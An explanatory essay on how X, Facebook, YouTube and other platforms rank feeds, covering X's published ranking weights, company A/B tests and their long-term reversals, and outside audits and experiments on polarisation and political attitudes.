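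| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Equivalent in likes | Weight in August 2026 | Equivalent in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| Report | −369 | −738 | −234 | −468 |

The 2023 formula also gave a weight of 75 to a reply that the post's author would then engage with, so it strongly favoured posts whose authors respond to replies. With the 2023 weights, the political provocation in Ana's feed would score 0.29 and the holiday photograph 0.185. With the August 2026 weights, the gap would be smaller, at 0.12 against 0.10. A comment in X's code, which JOPR discusses, confirms that the weights partly account for how rare each action is.

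The code gave paying users a more direct advantage. Twitter's blue checkmark had once marked accounts the company had verified as authentic and notable, but anyone could now get one by subscribing. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that the 2023 releases multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. If Ana followed two people whose posts each scored 0.10, and only one of them subscribed, the subscriber's post would rise to 0.40, and the other person would need a post four times as engaging to match it.

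That multiplier of 4 was unrelated to predicting Ana's response, and no study of her behaviour could have justified it. By 2025 the working parts of the code no longer contained the explicit boosts, but the ranking model still took an author's blue checkmark status as an input, so it could learn to favour or penalise subscribers.

### X's code in 2025 and 2026

Twitter, which Musk renamed X in July 2023, updated the public code that month and again in September 2025. The 2025 version included 30 weights for the ranking formula, all set to zero. With those settings every post would have the same score, so the weights X actually used must have come from elsewhere.

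X released a separate, rewritten codebase in January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reported that the company said it had removed hand-engineered features, the facts about posts and users that engineers had chosen as inputs, and that Musk promised a new release every four weeks. Engineers' judgements about what to reward remained. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter that examined the May 2026 release, found that the code still used a weighted sum of 22 actions, tuned by engineers, but the release did not include the weights.

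X finally published the working weights on 13 August, along with many of its filters. The release made the codebase 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes Keith Coleman, a vice-president at X, saying that outsiders could run some of the systems. X also began to let people who post at least ten times a month download a file showing whether it had put any labels on their account or posts. People who wanted a larger audience soon took an interest in the published weights. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* that copying a post's link was worth about 20 points, four times as much as a reply.

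On 20 October Musk announced two further changes, which Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described as a move away from relying primarily on likes, reposts and replies. The formula still included weights for likes and replies in early December, when Mick examined the latest release with the help of the AI model Claude. A like had risen to 0.708, while a report remained at −234. The changes to the weight on "not interested" were:

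| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" | Increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| August | −43.2 | |
| Late September | −47.52 | 10% |
| Mid-October | −52.272 | 10% |
| Early November | −53.07 | 1.5% |
| Early December | −55.72 | 5% |

Increases of exactly 10% suggest that somebody was adjusting the number in round steps, perhaps testing each one, instead of calculating the best value from data. Only the ratio between weights affects the order of posts, and the weight of a like rose as well. A predicted "not interested" therefore offset about 86 likes in August and 79 in December, even though the penalty in the table grew steadily.

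In November, X also added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and used Grok, a language model made by Musk's company xAI, to apply them. Engineers wrote that predicted replies would not count towards the score of a post with the reply label. If Grok gave that label to the provocation in Ana's feed, the post's score under the August weights would fall from 0.12 to 0.02 and the photograph would come first. X was again following the three-step pattern of naming a concept, using a model to detect it, and adjusting the ranking. Mick thinks the rule is probably in use, but the final switch is missing from the public code.

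Other parts of the December code had no effect on the feed. One rule, which was switched off, would have cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, for example if they got more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern X's engineers called "negativity". The formula also included a prediction of whether users would finish a video, but gave it a weight of zero. These parts show only what people at X were considering.

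### Adding predictions together

Most discussion of the code has been about the size of the weights. Li and Gao argue that adding the predictions together is an equally important choice, because enough likes can then make up for a lack of replies, which they call engagement fungibility. They class likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as more thoughtful responses. Among posts about the 2024 US election that drew the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement for those linking to low-credibility websites and 46% for those linking to high-credibility ones.

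Their proposed remedy is to reduce a post's score if the model predicts too little thoughtful engagement. Here is an invented example using the August weights for likes and replies. The rule halves the score of any post with less than a 1% chance of a reply:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Ordinary score | Score with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 20% | 0.4% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
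| News report | 6% | 1.4% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 recommender and simulated how posts would spread under different rules. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. Adding a threshold moved exposure away from those posts without reducing total engagement.

The result depends on a simulated audience and on the assumption that a reply shows thought, but an insult takes only seconds to write. The provocation in Ana's feed, with a 2% chance of a reply, would easily pass the 1% threshold. X's new label for posts that push people to reply suggests that its engineers also do not see every reply as a good sign. Still, the study shows that the shape of the formula, which people also choose, can matter as much as its weights.

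### Commercial and other objectives

The weights do not explain why a company wants the actions it rewards. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Recommendation Power*, compare what platforms do with what an independent adviser would recommend to the user, and list fifteen other objectives that may lead platforms away from that advice. Put in simpler words, they are:

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate gain | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; getting more money out of users; selling paid recommendations; creating more space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
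| Later gain | Engagement and retention; shaping how users see the options; directing demand to suit the company's operations; making people depend on its other services; protecting its position as a gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuading users on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Engagement is only one of the fifteen items and can conflict with the others. An online shop may rank its own brand first even if customers would engage more with a rival's. A video service may show a user something unfamiliar to find out whether they like it, even if that means less engagement in the short term.

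One design can serve several objectives. YouTube's use of watch time may have protected viewers from deceptive thumbnails, but it also gave the company more time to show advertisements. Twitter's boost for subscribers made a subscription more attractive, but it could also count as a safety measure, because Musk said that charging for verification was a way to keep out bots. The number 4 in the code is consistent with both explanations.

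Franck and Peitz describe this as an inferential gap between a design and its objective, and discuss counterfactuals, incentives and effects as ways to approach it. For Twitter, one could ask whether the company gave the same boost to non-paying accounts it knew were human. If it didn't, the wish to sell subscriptions is the more likely explanation, though managers may have wanted both. Emails, minutes and interviews would be better evidence of their aims than code.

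### What the published code leaves out

Bekavac and Mayer examined about 615,000 lines of X's code, in the version of September 2025. They started from the finished feed and worked backwards to find what produced each decision. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider could learn about them:

| Class | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The rule and its numbers | Posts older than 48 hours are ineligible for scoring |
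| Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the numbers in use | The 30 ranking weights |
| Interface only | A request to a system outside the public code | Grok's labels for spam and violence |
| Opaque | Little more than a name | A list of "evergreen" content with extra routes into the feed |

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where working code relied on something X had not published, including the trained models that score posts. Code can show that a model receives a fact about an author, such as a blue checkmark, but the effect of that fact depends on the model's weights, the millions of numbers it learned from data. The release also did not define "spam" or "low quality", because Grok made those judgements and passed on only the result. X published its weights in August 2026, which filled one of the largest gaps, but in a codebase that Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. Even someone who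 can run the new ranker would need Ana's history and the posts available at that moment to reproduce her feed.

A feature's presence in the code does not show that it affects anyone. Grok could label posts as politically left, right or neutral, but the engineers wrote in comments that this label is only for measurement and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict them, though they did find code, off by default, that could record how many posts of each kind a user had seen. The release does not show whether X used those records for anything else.

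Some of the code was out of date. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings that existed in the July 2023 version but were no longer defined, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. The 2025 feed never used the files that contained these references. A reader who searched the code for "competitor" could have wrongly concluded that the filter was still running.

A release also shows the algorithm at only one moment. Musk said in March 2023 that Twitter would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the company did not update the public code between July 2023 and September 2025. X published updates far more often in late 2026, so outsiders could follow a single weight from month to month, but they still had to trust that X was using the code it published. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, called the 2023 release highly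 redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* mentions the criticism that Musk has increased his own reach and that of accounts close to his views. Even if the public code contains no such boost, X could apply one elsewhere.

It is also impossible to tell from a formula alone how it affects users. Outside researchers have measured some effects of X's feed, and Bekavac and Mayer suggest using code to find the causes of such effects. If an experiment showed that the feed favoured one political side, for instance, the cause might be the selection of candidate posts, the weights, the advantage for subscribers or users' own clicks. To tell these apart, researchers would need the settings in use and records of which rules had affected which posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to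 request data that large platforms do not publish. It does not mention source code, but nothing in the relevant article excludes it.

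## Experiments run by the companies: which changes are kept

Companies run A/B tests to find out how a ranking change affects users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and that Meta runs hundreds of thousands. The paper came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Companies publish few of their results, so much of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents and workshops like this one, where staff often describe findings without releasing the data.

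### How a test decides a launch

Before an A/B test starts, engineers choose what to measure and how long the test will last. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large for chance must come from the change. Analysts commonly report the difference with a 95% margin of error:

difference ± 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of users in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much users within each group differ from one another.

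In a hypothetical two-week test with a million users in each group, people with the old feed open the app 10.00 times on average and people with the new feed 10.06 times. If the standard deviation is about 15 in both groups, the margin of error is 0.04, so the true increase is probably between 0.02 and 0.10 visits per user. A company that wants more visits would launch the change. With only 100,000 users in each group, the margin of error would be 0.13, and the company could not tell the same increase from chance.

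The average combines two kinds of user who responded in opposite ways:

| Users | Share of users | Visits with the old feed | Visits with the new feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, such as Ben | 20% | 40 | 40.8 | +2% |
| Light users, such as Ana | 80% | 2.5 | 2.375 | −5% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10.00 | 10.06 | +0.6% |

A change can raise the average number of visits even if four out of five users come less often, because heavy users make most of the visits. The statistics are sound, but the company has to decide whether to count every visit equally or every person equally, and in this case the two rules lead to opposite conclusions about the change.

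Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences in experiment results between countries, age groups, or heavy and light users, while others said such differences were rare. A company can also judge a change by its effect on the people most at risk. YouTube, for example, changed its recommender to reduce the amount of "unhealthy" content watched by the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

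Short tests give too much weight to active users, because someone who opens an app once a month has roughly a one in four chance of appearing in a one-week test. Managers also consider more than the test results, and Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions often depend on costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

### When a longer test reverses the result

Most industry experiments last two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over quarters or years. Longer tests reversed the early results for Facebook's formula with fewer quality terms and for YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos. When Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group.

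Facebook called the users with fewer quality terms its "minimal integrity holdout". Removing the terms against clickbait and against "adsfarm" pages had the largest effect. The finding that activity was higher after a month comes from a 2019 internal document, and the finding that it was lower after two years comes from a book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Facebook kept changing the rest of its software over those two years, so the later result may partly reflect how the missing terms interacted with newer features. YouTube's figures come from Cristos Goodrow, one of its executives, as quoted in another book.

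An experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggests how such reversals happen. The company deliberately gave some users less relevant results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, but gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Extra activity can therefore be an early sign that a service has become worse.

Reversals seem uncommon overall. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought reversals are overrepresented in the published literature because they make interesting stories. But they also named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more likely, so a rule that works for most tests may fail when a company decides how much clickbait to show. Two months would also have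 been too short to establish what Facebook learned after two years.

The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction does. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect follows a simple exponential curve, a two-week test measures only about 29% of it, and a measured loss of 0.1% of daily users would grow to about 0.34%. A small early loss of users could therefore outweigh a larger early gain in clicks.

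Longer tests have drawbacks too, because they keep a possibly better version from some users and require engineers to maintain two systems. A company that tests for only two weeks decides faster but makes more mistakes about changes whose effects build slowly.

Recent published tests vary in length and metric. Engineers at Pinterest ran a test from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group, and measured whether people returned to things they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that clicks on return visits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test on a short-video platform and concludes that the gains in viewing time indicate "sustained user value", but a week is too short to establish that.

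Instagram has also reduced its notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that people received significantly fewer each day and clicked on a larger share of them. Dropping the notifications people ignore would raise that share by itself, so this result does not show whether Instagram's users responded as Facebook's did after a year.

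### "Good for the world"

One leaked result shows that a launch metric limited how far Facebook would go to reduce content its users disliked. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) draws on an internal summary that The New York Times reviewed. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with large audiences were more likely to be rated "bad".

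Engineers trained a model on the answers to predict which posts users would consider bad, and lowered those posts in the feed. In early tests people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then lowered a larger set of posts by a smaller amount. People saw more objectionable content than with the first version, but they opened the app as often as before the change and spent as much time on it. Facebook approved the second version.

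The summary is unusually direct evidence of a motive, because the engineers wrote that they tried something else because sessions fell. A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the newspaper had no authority over such decisions. Both of his statements could be true even if a fall in sessions was enough to stop the stronger version.

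The article does not say how large the fall was or how long the tests ran. Sessions might have recovered, as watch time did on YouTube. Some of the lost visits may also have been unwanted by the users themselves, like the unwanted items in the model of a user with two sides.

Facebook also chose the wording of the question. Former employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that platforms can try different wordings until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. The survey recorded users' opinions, but the company had reason to expect which posts they would rate poorly.

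Executives can also act without waiting for a test. Days after the November 2020 US presidential election, Mark Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers. The change made CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep it, even though nobody knew how it would affect time spent on Facebook. Guy Rosen, who ran the integrity division, said Facebook had always meant the change to be temporary.

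### Surveys about single posts

Many companies now ask users about a single item just after they have seen it, for example whether a video was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook also used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

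The predictions are often poor. At the platform that reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers, the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in answers (0.2² = 0.04). If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, software picking which of two posts Ana would rate more highly will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Over millions of posts this small advantage can improve the average feed, but it is little help in judging what Ana thinks of any particular post.

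Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which users rate how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb marked a video as a good match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. Meta then tested the model in ranking on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

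A second team at Meta asked a different question. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just watched. They compared three surveys by adding the answers to a model that already used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day:

| Information in the model | Correct predictions |
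|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% |
| With "How likely are you to return…?" | 83.0% |
| With "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| With "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |

In a 14-day A/B test, reports of content fell by 1.36% and sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of 0.026, when ranking used predicted answers to the question about returning. The increase is about one extra session in every 3,300. According to the paper, these results do not establish any longer-term value to users.

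A company that picks survey questions by how well they predict retention will favour a question about coming back over one about whether the time was well spent. It would still be asking users for their opinion, but with the question that best serves its own goal. Users' opinions and the company's goal need not conflict, though. Meta's other team reported better retention after it used the question about interests in its ranking. The answers had added almost nothing to the prediction of who would return the next day, but that is a different task from finding out what would make more people return.

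### Retention as a sign of benefit

Companies have a reasonable case for caring about retention. A click records a reaction to a headline or thumbnail, whereas someone who comes back next month has had time to find out whether the service is worth using. Cunningham (2023), a former Facebook data scientist, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that leaders care most about long-run retention and would generally give up a substantial amount of engagement for it. In Lawfare, people with experience of working at and studying large platforms similarly argue that companies have to consider a platform's health if they want it to last.

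The experiments give this argument some support. Bing's worse results led to fewer return visits, and the quality terms that Facebook removed seem to have helped keep people active. Participants in a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held generally believed that many quality signals raise long-term retention. Companies also use those signals to satisfy advertisers, regulators and app stores, so using them does not prove that a company is acting for its users.

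Companies also use retention to defend personalised ranking. Several have kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and report that these users spend much less time on the platform and return less often. Twitter began such a holdout in 2016, and a 2022 paper found that users in it saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook tried a similar feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. Academics working with Meta later found larger falls in time spent during the 2020 US election.

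These comparisons do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the ordinary feeds also included quality terms and other adjustments, and the chronological ones usually kept some filters. Seeing fewer posts is also not necessarily a loss for the user. In Twitter's chronological holdout, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher. If that rate was a share of the posts people saw, they still saw about a third fewer abusive posts in total (0.62 × 1.08 ≈ 0.67).

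Retention can also rise for reasons unrelated to whether users benefit. One participant at the later workshop gave the example of a company that knows activity on day seven predicts activity on day 60, so it sends a notification every seven days. More people will be active on day seven, but their activity may no longer predict whether they are active on day 60.

A company could ask users directly whether they are better off, but ranking changes rarely shift the answers by much. In a 2018 holdout test, Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people that year found no difference in general well-being between users with the change and users who had been kept off it for six months. Across platforms, effects on well-being or political polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard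 deviations after one to six months. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile, and only very large tests can detect it. A test that finds no effect may have missed a small one, or one that works through something the two groups share.

### Effects outside the comparison

An A/B test on users misses anyone in neither group. If a new formula spreads a false accusation against a shopkeeper who has no account, the test will record her neighbours' clicks and comments but not the customers she loses. If the rumour causes a panic in her town, it will affect residents in both groups, so even a survey of the whole town would show little difference between the two groups.

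Creators pose a similar problem because both groups watch the same ones. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) explains that a test which divides only the users therefore cannot measure effects on creators. A company can divide the creators instead, but they compete for the same viewers, which biases the result, as *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes. In an invented example, 100 creators share 1,000 views a day, and the company tests a boost that makes a creator's videos 50% more likely to appear:

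| Situation | Views per boosted creator | Views per other creator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the boost | – | 10 |
| Half the creators have it | 12 | 8 |
| Everyone has it | 10 | – |

In the test, boosted creators get 50% more views than the rest, but all the views they gain come from the other creators. If the company launches the boost for everyone, each creator will get exactly as many views as before.

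Groups can also affect each other through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which data from one group also trains the other group's algorithm. Suppose a new recommender shows people unfamiliar videos, and the resulting data show that people like Ana enjoy videos about beekeeping. If the old recommender is trained on the same records, it will start to recommend beekeeping videos too, and the test will understate the new recommender's benefit.

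Small tests tend to favour the existing system for another reason, according to Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. They work at the games platform Roblox, which tested a new thumbnail format and found no clear effect, but saw its key metrics improve after launch. One explanation is that creators redesigned their thumbnails only once everybody could see the new format. Changes to the ranking objective also did better after launch than in tests, though the paper gives no figures for any of these gains. If creators respond only after launch, tests could also miss any harm their responses cause.

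One remedy is to divide viewers and creators together, so that each group of viewers sees only its own group of creators. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this separation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, in a test that gave every group the same ranking. When they cut the share of creators available to a group from 70% to 10%, viewing time for new and unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a smaller group with 2% of viewers and creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

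Viewing fell because people had fewer videos to choose from and so were less likely to get an excellent match. If excellent matches are rare but much better than ordinary ones, Shen and colleagues show that the loss is approximately:

loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

Here p is the share of creators that remains, and a smaller α means that more of the enjoyment comes from rare, outstanding matches. With α = 10, keeping half the creators reduces enjoyment by about 7%, and keeping a tenth reduces it by about 21%. The number of videos on the platform does not appear in the formula, so in this case even a very large company cannot avoid the loss. It can either let its groups affect each other or separate them and test the change on a poorer feed than the one its users will get.

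## Experiments and audits by outside researchers

Outside researchers cannot separate a platform's creators and viewers into groups, as Snap's engineers did, and they can seldom change a feed without permission. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, explains that testing a platform's features in the real world generally requires the company's cooperation, which companies rarely give. Meta did cooperate with academics during the 2020 US election. Other researchers have paid people to change their settings or install a browser extension, a small program that can record or rearrange a feed before the user sees it.

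Most of this research concerns American politics, and much of it measures affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards the other party's supporters rather than disagreement over policy. A common measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a party from 0 to 100.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, audited Twitter's ranked feed with the help of 806 American users. The audit had three steps:

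1. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and covered the page so that the person could not see them yet.
2. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.
3. The participant read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including how angry its author seemed, how it made her feel, and whether she wanted to see tweets like it.

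If Ana follows angry people, she will see angry tweets in any order. Comparing the ranked feed with the newest tweets from accounts she chose removes much of that influence. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one:

| What participants judged | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
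| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would put the average tweet in the ranked feed at about the 59th percentile of the chronological feed for partisanship, and a difference of 0.47 would put it at the 68th for anger. The results were similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the tweets' content instead. With the ranked feed, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether people come back to their feeds.

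The last two rows show the gap between stated and revealed preferences. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants in this audit liked the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and liked its political tweets less. The claim that ranking by engagement shows people what they do not want therefore holds in this audit for political tweets, but not for tweets as a whole. The comparison also sets time spent by one group of people against survey answers from another, so it cannot be used to calculate the moreishness in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

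Similarly, a newer study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences found that X shows people more of what they hate, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More* (2026).

### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see. Each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets scored 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want to. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

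The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ranked one, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose Ana supports the Democrats, and her twenty tweets include two that insult Republicans and two that insult Democrats. If she says yes to the first pair and no to the second, her new feed has half as many insults, all aimed at Republicans.

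The researchers then tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. It also added a value that the participants had not expressed, since they had no preference between the tied tweets.

An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own party deliberately, not only by reflex. Their simulation also had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if a feed could find enough of them.

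The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a large national survey, and the audit captured only single moments. The audit compared the ranked feed as a whole with a chronological one, so it cannot show whether the extra anger came from the weight on replies, the tweets by strangers or the boost for paying subscribers. It also measured how people felt just after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

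### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

To find lasting effects, researchers have to change what people see for weeks and then measure their views. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Guess told Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where he works, that the academics helped decide which data to collect, what to ask and how to design the experiments.

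People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project gave similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the opposing political side, but none of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. In another experiment, removing reshared posts also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

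Critics later pointed out that the comparison group had not been using Facebook's ordinary feed. University College Dublin, where one of these critics now works, reports that Meta began introducing 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the start of November 2020 that made untrustworthy election news less visible. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed that Guess and colleagues had used for comparison.

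Suppose, as an invented example, that untrustworthy sources normally supply 5% of what people see in the ranked feed and 4.5% in the chronological one. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, to 3.8%, and leave the chronological feed's share unchanged, a researcher would conclude that ranking reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources, although it normally increases it. The 24% is a real estimate for a companion study, quoted in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). But according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*, the public does not know exactly when most of the measures applied or what they did.

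The dispute is most relevant to what people saw. The study compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean ranked one, so its result may not apply to ordinary times. The dispute does not show that the chronological feed changed anyone's attitudes after all.

The same objection applies to a more recent paper. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), researchers cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. They found no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among users who had previously seen the most content of this kind. UTS replies that the researchers treated any source their methods did not catch as trustworthy. For COVID vaccines, unflagged misleading material had an estimated 46 times the total impact of everything fact-checkers caught. The experiment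 is good evidence about cutting content from sources already identified as untrustworthy in late 2020, but much weaker evidence about misleading content in general.

Cunningham (2023) raised a different problem in a commentary on the first Meta experiments. Changing the feed for a month and a half altered affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States had grown by 1.1 standard deviations. If ranking had caused half of that growth at a steady rate over ten years, a month and a half would account for only about 0.007 standard deviations, well within the range the experiments allow. The experiments therefore rule out a large, fast effect but not a slow one. Cunningham also sees other reasons to doubt that social media has contributed much to polarisation.

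Such results also become outdated quickly. The political scientist Kevin Munger noted that the first papers appeared 32 months after the experiments, by which time TikTok had changed how social media distributes content.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues removed the algorithm for people who were mostly used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested switching people from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, roughly three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed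 and the rest the chronological one.

The researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The effects, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
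| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the effects in the first column, except the zero in the last row, but it could explain all of those in the second. An effect of 0.12 would move an average person from the 50th to about the 55th percentile. Put another way, 25% of people who switched to the algorithm called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

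The lack of an effect in the second column is not due to a small sample. About 3,760 people had started on the algorithmic feed and about 1,210 on the chronological one, so the experiment could have detected a smaller change from switching the algorithm off than from switching it on.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

To find an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed:

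| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm added fewer than three conservative posts per hundred, which seems like a small change to have moved opinions, but people who switched it on also became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off did not change the kinds of accounts they followed.

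Suppose Ana has always used the chronological feed. She switches to the algorithmic feed, finds an activist persuasive and follows him. If she switches back, she still sees his posts because she still follows him. An experiment that measured only the switch back would find that removing the algorithm had no effect on her opinions, even though the algorithm had helped to form them.

This would also explain the Facebook result, and it complicates every comparison with a chronological feed. In Milli and colleagues' audit, for example, participants had found some of the accounts in the chronological baseline through the ranked feed. The audit may therefore understate how much the algorithm changed what people saw.

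The explanation is plausible but not established. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found the asymmetry, but an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could have affected both the choice of feed and the response to it. The data on followed accounts covered only 2,387 participants, and most people self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

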